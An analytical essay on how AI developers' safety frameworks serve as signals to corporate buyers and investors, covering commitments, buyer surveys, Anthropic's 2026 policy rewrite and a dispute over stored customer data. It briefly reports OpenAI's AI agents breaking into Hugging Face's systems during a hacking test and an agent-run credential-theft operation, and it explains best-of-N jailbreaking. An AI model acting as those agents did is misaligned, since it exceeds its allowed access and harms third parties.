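# How AI safety frameworks are used to win corporate customers, government contracts and investors

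## What a safety framework promises, and why a buyer might pay for it

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for, the levels of ability that trigger action, and the safeguards it will then put in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. All three concern harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

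Developers wrote their safety frameworks for governments, the public and their own staff. But they also sell to banks, law firms and ministries and raise money from investors, all of whom want to know whether the developer is careful. A published framework gives developers a document they can show them. How much it should reassure them depends on what the developer has promised and whether an outsider could tell if the developer broke that promise.

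### What the developer commits to

The policies start from a short list of dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. The three abilities they most often list are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automation of AI research. OpenAI's list stays short because the company adds an ability only if it can measure the ability and trace a path from it to a severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or irreversible. Biased hiring advice and leaked customer files would not meet these conditions.

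The developer sets trigger levels for each ability. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without help. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the trigger for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use one.

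The developer then tests the model to see how close it is to the capability levels set in the framework. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that the model should cross before it reaches the level itself. The quality of the testing matters a lot because a careless test gives a low score, which means no extra safeguards. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

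The safeguards fall into two groups. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, such as automatic filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of customers who need an exemption, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters.

A promise to stop when a model reaches a trigger level before the safeguards are ready is expensive for a developer to keep. All twelve frameworks include some safeguards on use, some form of oversight and some procedure for updating the policy, but METR found conditions for halting a release in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Where such conditions exist, they tend to make allowances for what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment" not to train or deploy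 models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the company has committed to delay only where it has a clear lead over its rivals, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff must halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may take into account that similar models with few safeguards are already on the market.

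OpenAI has since had to use its top level, Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, the company rated its new model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that OpenAI was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its requirements slow the pace of releases. A trigger level can therefore delay a developer's work. This case is not clear evidence of that, however, because the pause also followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's own AI agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said at the time that it needed an approach that went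 beyond its existing framework.

### From a voluntary policy to a legal duty

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic's first version took effect on September 19 of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 17, 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit of governments and developers, sixteen companies agreed to adopt such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI.

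The frameworks change often. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its RSP lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and another four between February and May 2026. Version 3.4 followed in July. A customer who read the policy before signing a contract in January 2026 would have had five new versions to read by the end of July.

Lawmakers then adopted the idea. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most capable models. In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act commit to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When it announced RSP version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described all three as requirements to create and publish frameworks,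 and counted them as a success for the original policy.

That success makes it harder for a seller to stand out. In the autumn of 2023, a buyer could learn something from Anthropic having a framework when its competitors did not. Once every large developer must publish one, a buyer can infer from its existence only that the developer is obeying the law. To distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, the buyer must judge the content of the policy, whether outsiders review it, and how well the developer has kept to it, all of which take much more work.

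Anthropic has responded by maintaining two documents. Anthropic (2026) explains in its online Transparency Hub that its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 addresses SB 53 and other legal duties, while the RSP remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for example, which the RSP's trigger levels do not name. A buyer who asks for "the safety framework" could get either document.

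### What buyers usually mean by safety

When a hospital or an insurer asks whether an AI product is safe, it mostly wants to know whether the seller will keep its data private, whether hackers can get at that data, and whether the model gives correct answers. Anthropic's hub addresses these concerns at length, covering the confidentiality of customers' content, their right to opt out of having it used for training, audit logs, role-based permissions, and an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. These are not part of the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risks such as pandemics.

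Keeping customer data safe benefits the customer, but stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon benefits everyone, including people who bought from a competitor. Even a buyer who understood the RSP perfectly would therefore have little selfish reason to pay extra for it. A buyer might still do so for a few reasons. A company that tests carefully for rare disasters may also be careful with passwords, so a buyer can treat the framework as a sign of good habits in general. A buyer may also fear the embarrassment of having chosen the supplier that caused a scandal. A government department is supposed to care about the public as a whole. And the Hugging Face break-in suggests that the two kinds of safety are becoming more closely linked, since an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can damage an ordinary business directly.

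The two kinds can also conflict. A filter that blocks questions about weapons will sometimes block a legitimate chemist's questions, and a developer that wants to catch misuse has a reason to keep records that its customers would like deleted.

Buyers also confuse the safety framework with the usage policy. The framework sets out what the developer must do before it trains or releases a model. The usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model afterwards, such as running scams or inciting violence. A developer can move a risk from one to the other. Fortune reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it chose to handle some risks through its terms of service instead, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by monitoring for violations. After such a move, the developer no longer has to test for the risk before release,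 and users become responsible for avoiding the prohibited uses.

A buyer can run into the framework in four places:

- **Sales material.** The seller picks the words on product pages and in "trust centres", and can leave out whatever it likes.
- **Questionnaires.** The buyer's purchasing staff choose the questions, and the seller's staff write the answers.
- **Contracts.** A promise becomes enforceable here if the parties write it in. A framework that stays on a website can change the next day without the customer's consent. Influence can also run the other way: under the RSP, an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews Anthropic's major contracts for consistency with the policy.
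- **Offering documents.** When a company sells shares to the public it files a prospectus, and securities law makes it answer for false statements to investors.

### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

A buyer can judge the colour of a coat before paying for it, and the quality of a restaurant after one meal. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third kind of quality, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so he never learns whether he needed the operation. Economists now call such products credence goods. Darby and Karni argued that competition does not eliminate fraud in these markets because detecting it costs buyers money, and that sellers are restrained by the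 chance that customers will find out and go elsewhere.

Protection from catastrophic risk is close to a pure credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. If a bank uses a model for a year and no terrorist releases a pathogen, the bank has learned almost nothing about how well the developer tested for biological weapons, because an attack was very unlikely anyway. The bank can judge reliability much sooner, since it would notice within weeks if the model was misreading loan agreements.

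If buyers cannot inspect quality, a careful seller needs some other way to prove it. Michael Spence gave the classic answer in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). His model has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to employers who cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing, but each unit costs the less able worker 1 and the more able worker one half. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. Meeting the requirement raises the wage by 1. It costs the less able worker *y*, so that worker stays away if *y* is above 1. It costs the more able worker *y*/2, so that worker goes to school if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups correctly, even though the schooling is useless. If schooling cost both groups the same, no requirement would sort them.

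Writing and publishing a policy costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one, so by Spence's test the document was a poor signal even before the laws arrived. A stop clause is a better signal, because a developer that has already built its safeguards loses little when a model reaches a trigger level, while an unprepared one has to wait for months. Heavy spending on safeguards is also a good signal if buyers can see it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power it uses to run the monitored models, which is far more than a document costs, but customers can't confirm that estimate.

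### A worked example

How the incentives play out is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Buyers pay a total premium of $4m to a seller they think is careful. A real policy, with proper tests and safeguards, costs the seller $3m. A hollow policy, a good document backed by few real tests or safeguards, costs $0.2m. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so the seller earns the premium with either one. If someone exposes a hollow policy, the seller loses $10m in cancelled contracts, legal costs and lost trust.

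The real policy earns $4m − $3m = $1m. The hollow one earns $4m − $0.2m = $3.8m, less $10m multiplied by the chance of exposure, *p*. The real policy earns more only when 1 > 3.8 − 10*p*, or when *p* is above 28%.

Now suppose that a seller who is exposed loses only the $4m premium. The real policy is then more profitable only when 1 is greater than 3.8 − 4*p*, so the threshold rises to 2.8/4, or 70%.

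| Chance of exposure | Real policy | Hollow policy, $10m loss | Hollow policy, $4m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.0m | $2.8m | $3.4m |
| 28% | $1.0m | $1.0m | $2.7m |
| 50% | $1.0m | −$1.2m | $1.8m |
| 70% | $1.0m | −$3.2m | $1.0m |

The $2.8m in both sums is what a seller saves by having a hollow policy instead of a real one. Both kinds of seller collect the premium, so doubling it to $8m while keeping the $10m loss leaves the threshold at 28%. The premium has to exceed $3m for a real policy to make commercial sense, but raising it above that level does nothing to deter hollow policies. The chance of exposure and the loss that follows are what deter them. If the loss is below $2.8m because most customers stay, the hollow policy is more profitable even when exposure is certain.

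The example leaves out that some of the people who run AI companies want to avoid a catastrophe for its own sake, and would pay for real safeguards at a commercial loss. It also leaves out that a real policy may fail in public through bad luck. But it is about right on what buyers and investors contribute. They can make exposure more likely by asking for evidence, and they can increase the company's loss by leaving.

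### Do customers pull standards up?

People who follow the industry disagree about whether buyers do either of these things. The optimistic view is called the "race to the top", and Anthropic has been its chief advocate. Anthropic says it hoped that announcing its policy would push other developers to introduce similar ones, so that companies competed to strengthen their safeguards. The commercial argument for this is strong. Large corporate buyers fear scandal, employ people to vet suppliers, and sign contracts big enough that a developer notices losing one. They don't need to understand biology as long as they prefer the supplier with the better record. A developer that loses a bank to a more careful rival will copy the rival, which must then do more to stay ahead. In that case, competition would strengthen safeguards faster than lawmakers do.

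Developers appear to copy each other. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies have since built filters against weapons questions much like Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its 2025 framework that two of its internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped with its criteria. This doesn't show that customers were the cause, because governments were pressing for frameworks over the same period, and researchers take ideas with them when they move between these companies.

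On the pessimistic view, a purchasing officer cannot check something that the developer itself struggles to measure. Anthropic, for example, admits to a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass the quick tests for biological knowledge but nobody can say with confidence whether they have crossed the threshold. So the officer asks only whether a framework exists. Sellers notice that the document brings in as much business as the work behind it, and the work starts to look like waste. Candour may even hurt a developer. One that tests thoroughly and declares a threshold crossed takes on expensive safeguards and bad headlines, which a competitor that tests less thoroughly avoids. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic cited this incentive, created by its own old policy, as a reason for the 2026 rewrite. They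 add that the new policy still relies largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact.

Outsiders see little of how a company follows its safety framework. In a 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal. The lapses were small and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but a customer probably could not have found out otherwise.

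Still, there is some chance that a hollow policy will be exposed. Under Anthropic's current RSP, at least 200 employees see each full Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Journalists and government testers also examine the company. Buyers who could not uncover a hollow policy themselves could learn about it from the news and act on it.

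Both views predict that developers will publish frameworks and that buyers will like them, but they differ on what happens when a developer weakens or breaks its policy, which evidence can test. The developer should lose sales or have to offer better terms if buyers reward the substance, but not if they only reward having a document. A lack of reaction doesn't settle the question, since a buyer may have read the change and found it reasonable. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's 2026 rewrite at first but came to accept much of it after a closer look. So for each case we need to find out whether the buyer looked at the policy, whether the policy changed the choice of supplier, the price or the terms, and whether anything followed when the developer weakened or broke it.

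## Anthropic's safety reputation and its corporate customers

Anthropic published the first safety framework and sells mainly to businesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that its safety work helps it to sell. In February 2026 the company dropped the best-known promise in the framework, so we can compare how customers behaved before and after.

### Where the policy turns up in the sales pitch

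Buyers can easily find the RSP on Anthropic's website, where it is the first entry in the company's Transparency Hub. But Anthropic arranged the hub around its voluntary commitments, such as the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers and the pledges from the Seoul summit, and it asks policymakers and "the AI community" for feedback. The entry for enterprise customers comes much later, in a list of cybersecurity measures, and does not mention the RSP. Buyers can get the results of outside assessments of Anthropic's cybersecurity from a separate Trust Center.

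Anthropic says in the hub that its certificates, such as ISO/IEC 42001, provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That certificate covers how a company manages its AI systems and does not confirm the result of any particular test. The line could mislead a hurried reader into thinking that an auditor had checked the RSP's tests for biological weapons.

Executives link safety to sales much more openly when they talk to journalists. The fullest account is a *Fortune* profile by Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, which has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Kahn writes that many business customers find Claude harder to push into giving out bioweapon instructions, company secrets or hate speech. Of these, the RSP covers only bioweapons. Kate Jensen, who until shortly before had run Anthropic's sales and partnerships, described what most people would call reliability.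 She said that a lot of customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and that the test is "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

### Amodei's argument

Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic's founders had no idea at first how they would make money, and that they later found "synergies" between safety work and building models that companies want to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

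Part of Amodei's argument is that the same research helps prevent catastrophe and gives companies the models they want. Anthropic studies alignment, which means getting a model to follow people's intentions and instructions, and interpretability, which means working out from a model's insides why it gave a particular answer. Someone who worries about catastrophe wants progress on both, since a very powerful system that ignores instructions could do terrible damage. An insurance company wants the same progress because a model that ignores instructions will mishandle its claims. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarizes the argument: companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and Amodei thinks we also need such models to avoid disaster.

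Amodei also thinks that selling to companies gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. A developer that relies on consumers for revenue tends to end up selling their attention to advertisers, he says, and so has a reason to make its products addictive, whereas companies pay for useful work.

There is some evidence that customers do choose on these grounds. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt that Claude was more secure than its competitors. The pressure came especially from finance and health care, where a leak is expensive. Kahn says that public safety benchmarks run by independent organisations support the customers' view. Buyers can check this sort of safety much more easily than protection from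 a pandemic, because a tester can spend an afternoon trying to trick Claude and a rival model into revealing a password, and count how often each one does.

The RSP contributes to this in a limited way. Under the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its filters against dangerous requests, and Kahn lists these filters among the things that make Claude secure. So some of what Anthropic spends to meet the RSP probably also improves a product that banks like.

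The overlap does not extend to the most demanding part of the policy, the promise to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. That promise delays the model and gives customers no direct benefit. Anthropic makes a similar point in version 3.0 of the RSP, explaining that it sets itself public safety goals because the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Amodei seems to be right about reliability and resistance to trickery, but customers would pay for those anyway, so they are the parts of safety that least need a framework to protect them.

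The other customers in Kahn's profile gave reasons that have little to do with safety. Figma, which makes design software, chose Claude for one of its products because its code was "consistently impressive". The drug company Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to 10 to 15 minutes. Microsoft found Claude better at handling Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations, and IBM liked its ability to work with old programming languages. None of these companies gave the RSP as their reason, and neither did Salesforce. Kahn thinks Claude has won business customers largely by doing better than its rivals at the tasks those customers care about.

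### What surveys of buyers found

Two venture capital firms regularly survey corporate buyers, and each has invested in one of the developers it ranks. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published annual surveys in November 2024 (Menlo Ventures, 2024) and December 2025 (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*), with a mid-year update between them (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, published *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). CIOs are chief information officers, the executives in charge of companies' computer systems.

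Surveys by sponsors without a stake in a developer are less helpful on this question. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), by the business school group Wharton Human-AI Research and the consultancy GBK Collective, surveyed American business leaders in June and July 2025. Its stated objectives cover companies' AI use, spending, returns and effects on staff, but not how they choose a supplier. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports results from the firm's own survey of 820 people in the first half of 2026. These figures need some caution because Futurum works for many technology companies, including some that the article discusses, and warns that a language model wrote the article and no editor checked it.

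| Survey | When | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 2024 | 600 US enterprise respondents | Reasons for moving to a new model | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, new capabilities 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2025 | 100 CIOs in 15 industries | Purchasing criteria | Security and cost gained ground on accuracy and reliability |
| Menlo Ventures | June–July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups | Whether and why they changed model | 11% changed supplier; performance drove decisions |
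| Tully and colleagues | Late 2025 | About 500 US decision-makers | Where the money goes | Anthropic first, mainly because of coding |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 senior executives at very large companies | Which models they use, and for what | OpenAI first; Anthropic gaining because of better models |
| Futurum Group | Early 2026 | 820 decision-makers | Obstacles to adopting AI | Reliability 55%, privacy and security 53% |

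Menlo's 2024 result is the most favorable to the view that safety sells, but it is weaker than it looks. Willison (2024), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage. "Security and safety" was a single answer, so respondents worried about stolen customer records and those worried about engineered pandemics would both have picked it. I suspect many more were worried about stolen records. The four reasons also lie within five percentage points of each other. Even if Menlo had drawn its 600 respondents at random and all of them had answered this question, each figure would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so another sample could easily have put price or performance first. In the same passage, Menlo attributes Anthropic's gains to some companies moving to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

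By 2025, Menlo attributed Anthropic's rise almost entirely to performance. Its mid-year update credited Anthropic's lead in writing code, a newer training method, and Anthropic's success in teaching models to use tools. In December, Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on using models through an API, which lets a company build a model into its own software. OpenAI had 27% and Google 21%. Tully and colleagues attributed Anthropic's share to coding, where they estimated it had 54% of the market.

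Andreessen Horowitz's respondents cared about security, and the more than two dozen buyers interviewed for its May 2025 survey emphasised it heavily. But security here mostly means protecting the buyer's data. One buyer said that "all the models perform well enough now" for most tasks, which made price more important. In January 2026, about 80% of the firm's respondents were comfortable letting a developer host its models for them directly, up from about 40% in March 2024. Wang and colleagues describe this as increased trust in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic alike, so it doesn't show whether a stricter safety policy earns a developer more trust.

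Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz disagree about who is ahead, and each ranks the company it has invested in first. Andreessen Horowitz found that 78% of its respondents used OpenAI's models in live products and 44% used Anthropic's. Different methods explain some of the gap with Menlo's figures. Menlo included startups and counted only spending through APIs, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed large companies and left out the coding startups that buy a lot from Anthropic. OpenAI told Kahn that Menlo's numbers were unreliable, but figures that both developers gave to investors in 2025 showed Anthropic slightly ahead in API revenue, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

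The two firms' conflicts of interest matter less for explaining why Anthropic grew, because there the firms agree. Menlo would profit from the view that customers choose Claude for its safety, but in 2025 it credited coding instead. Andreessen Horowitz's respondents also pointed to better models. That firm warns that it did not pick its respondents at random and that they may be more advanced in their use of AI than most companies, so the agreement between two imperfect samples is reassuring but not conclusive. None of the published results separates preventing catastrophes from protecting data, so they would not reveal a small group of buyers who cared about the RSP.

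Many purchases also never reach anyone whose job is to read policies. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, against 7% for ordinary software, and that the share is close to 40% if it includes employees who pay with their own cards. They think AI tools are useful enough to "short-circuit standard procurement processes". Many of the CIOs in the May 2025 survey said they bought ChatGPT because their employees already loved it and knew the name. Engineers who use Claude for months before the purchasing department hears about it have probably not asked how Anthropic tests its models for chemical weapons risks.

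### The rewrite of February 24, 2026

Customers who did care about the RSP had a reason to react in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to go ahead without adequate safeguards, in its words "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Anthropic replaced this in version 3.0, arguing that a careful developer that stops on its own may make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would set the pace, while the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest requirements are now in the second group.

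An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
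- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay for as long as it takes to match them.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind, Anthropic has made no promise to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. This is probably the most likely situation, since several developers are so close together, and it is the one in which the old promise would have hurt Anthropic the most. Version 3.1, which came out in April, states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but a customer cannot rely on this because any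 company is free to pause.

The rewrite also gave outsiders more information. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it will publicly grade its progress toward those goals. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous to justify going ahead with a model, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. A buyer who wanted evidence more than promises could reasonably have preferred the new policy.

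The product that customers were already using changed very little. Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving its existing safeguards against known types of chemical and biological weapons, so Claude was no easier to misuse on February 25 than on February 23. Because the old promise was about future models, a bank with a contract for Claude could have read both versions carefully and found nothing to complain about on its own behalf.

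### What advisers told chief information officers

TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* covered the rewrite together with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head three days later. Dion Hinchliffe, an analyst at Futurum, said that CIOs want suppliers whose principles hold up under political pressure, because buying AI is "a decade-long bet". He advised companies to separate their own AI rules from any one supplier's policy, spread their risk over several models and run their own checks, although his comment about principles sounds like a reason to punish a supplier that changes its policy. Kate O'Neill, a consultant, also advised companies to build their own controls instead of relying on what a supplier has published.

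This is good advice for problems that a company can see for itself, such as biased answers or leaked files. It does nothing about catastrophic misuse, since a bank's monitoring cannot stop another customer from using the same model to make a pathogen. It may even weaken the commercial case for a strict framework, because the more a company protects itself against its supplier's bad decisions, the less it minds them. Each buyer is better off following the advice, but if they all do, the developer loses a reason to keep its promises.

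TechTarget also described the rewrite as a transfer of risk from a supplier that tests less to the companies that use its models. But Version 3.0 kept the testing and removed only an automatic stop, and the harms that the stop was meant to prevent would fall on the public, not especially on Anthropic's customers.

By September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents with Anthropic's agents, some of the advice had become more demanding. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Lauren Kornutick of the research firm Gartner suggested that companies require an independent assessment when they buy from outside suppliers, without waiting for a law, and that those with the capacity raise their concerns directly with developers. If large customers did this, they would increase the chance that someone exposes a hollow policy, the number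 that mattered most in the earlier worked example. Kornutick's recommendation suggests that this was not yet normal practice, though one analyst's advice is limited evidence.

TechTarget's article on the rewrite names no customer that objected to it or left over it. This is only weak evidence that customers accepted the rewrite, because companies are happy to be quoted about a supplier they like, as Figma was, but have little reason to tell a journalist why they dropped one. A customer in the middle of a contract may also have complained in private and waited for the renewal date.

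### Revenue after the rewrite

Anthropic was growing very fast at the time. Kahn reported in December 2025 that it was heading for a run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of close to $10 billion by the end of that year. The reported run rate was $14 billion on February 12, 2026, twelve days before the rewrite, then over $30 billion on April 6 and over $47 billion in May.

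Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that customers didn't care about the pause commitment, because too much else happened in the same weeks. Anthropic had just released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its coding products were spreading inside companies, and Wang and colleagues found that coding, which uses a lot of computing per task, accounted for much of Anthropic's growing share of spending. The Pentagon dispute may have attracted customers who admired Anthropic's position and driven away others who work for the government. Demand for language models was also rising generally, and the large companies in Andreessen Horowitz's January survey expected to spend about 65% more on them in 2026 than in the year before.

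Customers who did object may also have found it hard to leave. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of the 150 respondents had changed supplier in the previous year. Many of the CIOs surveyed in May 2025 said switching had become harder, because a company that has built a long automated process on one model has to rewrite its instructions and retest everything to move to another. Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of the consultancy West Monroe, told TechTarget that it is harder still to take away a tool that employees are used to.

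Growth on this scale could easily have hidden a serious customer reaction to the rewrite. If customers worth a twentieth of Anthropic's February revenue had left in protest, the company would have lost about $0.7 billion a year. Over the same eight weeks its run rate rose by more than $16 billion, so the loss would have been less than 5% of the gain, and nobody outside the company could have seen it in the totals.

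But the same calculation is discouraging for the race to the top, which depends on developers noticing the customers they lose. Anthropic's sales staff may have heard complaints, but any lost revenue was small beside what the company was gaining. Even if some customers cared, they probably gave Anthropic little commercial reason to regret the change.

### Did customers want faster releases?

Another possibility is that customers welcomed the rewrite. TechTarget pointed out that without automatic stops Anthropic can release more capable models sooner, which benefits companies that want the latest technology. Buyers move to new models quickly, so they would have noticed a six-month pause. Menlo found that within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to the new Sonnet model, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. In January 2026, 75% of the Anthropic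 customers in Andreessen Horowitz's survey had one of its two most advanced models in live use.

The timing does not fit well, though, because Opus 4.6 came out under the old policy, so the rewrite cannot have sped up its release. Anthropic announced on February 10 that the model had not crossed the RSP's threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The old policy was therefore getting closer to causing real trouble for Anthropic, but it had not yet kept a product from the customers whose spending rose that spring. Any benefit to them from the rewrite would have come later in the year. Liking new models is also very different from wanting weaker safeguards, and I think it more likely that most buyers never considered the pause commitment.

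Corporate buyers' habits probably did help bring about the rewrite, even if none of them ever asked Anthropic to drop its promise. Anthropic's stated reason was that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. A careless developer can only do this if its models attract the customers, investors and researchers that the careful one needs. Corporate buyers who switch to the best model within weeks, whoever makes it, are a large part of why a unilateral pause is so expensive.

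## The dispute over thirty days of stored customer data

Less than four months after Anthropic rewrote its RSP without visible protest, its corporate customers objected to a safety decision, and the company changed it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under that contract term, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and the model's answers after processing them. Customers now had to let Anthropic store both for 30 days. Any customer could buy Fable 5, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for these models, with no opt-out.

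### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Even with zero data retention, a developer can filter each request as it arrives, but it can't compare requests with one another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If a filter stopped 99.9% of these attempts (an invented figure) and each had an independent chance of success, an attacker who sent 500 variations would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39). Anyone with the stored text would see hundreds of nearly identical requests from one account.

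Stolen passwords and access keys are a similar problem, because each of a thief's requests can look ordinary on its own. According to a security blogger's reading in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it had caught several attacks on customers through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives further evidence that attackers spread their work out. It describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the case in its September threat report, but also said that, with one exception, none of the misuse it disrupted between December and August involved Fable or Mythos-class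 models. Most of the known attackers were therefore using models that the 30-day rule didn't cover. Anthropic based the rule on what the new models could do, and had little experience yet of how people misused them.

### Whether the safety framework required it

The RSP did not require the rule, because Anthropic's main reason for storing data was cyberattacks, and the RSP has no trigger level for them. But the RSP did prompt the work that preceded the rule, since Anthropic had promised, in the roadmap of safety goals that accompanies the policy, an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. According to the roadmap's list of updates, leadership received the report on March 29, and the company then had six weeks to set a public follow-up goal or announce that it would not.

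On May 5 it announced that it would not. It had begun "a major project" on retention for certain future models, and expected its other internal processes to keep the work moving. The rule took effect five weeks later. Management made that decision separately, though it grew out of a study the RSP had prompted, and the risk report defended it two months afterwards. A customer who followed the roadmap in May could have learned that a change was coming, but not that it would end zero data retention.

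### Why regulated customers could not accept it

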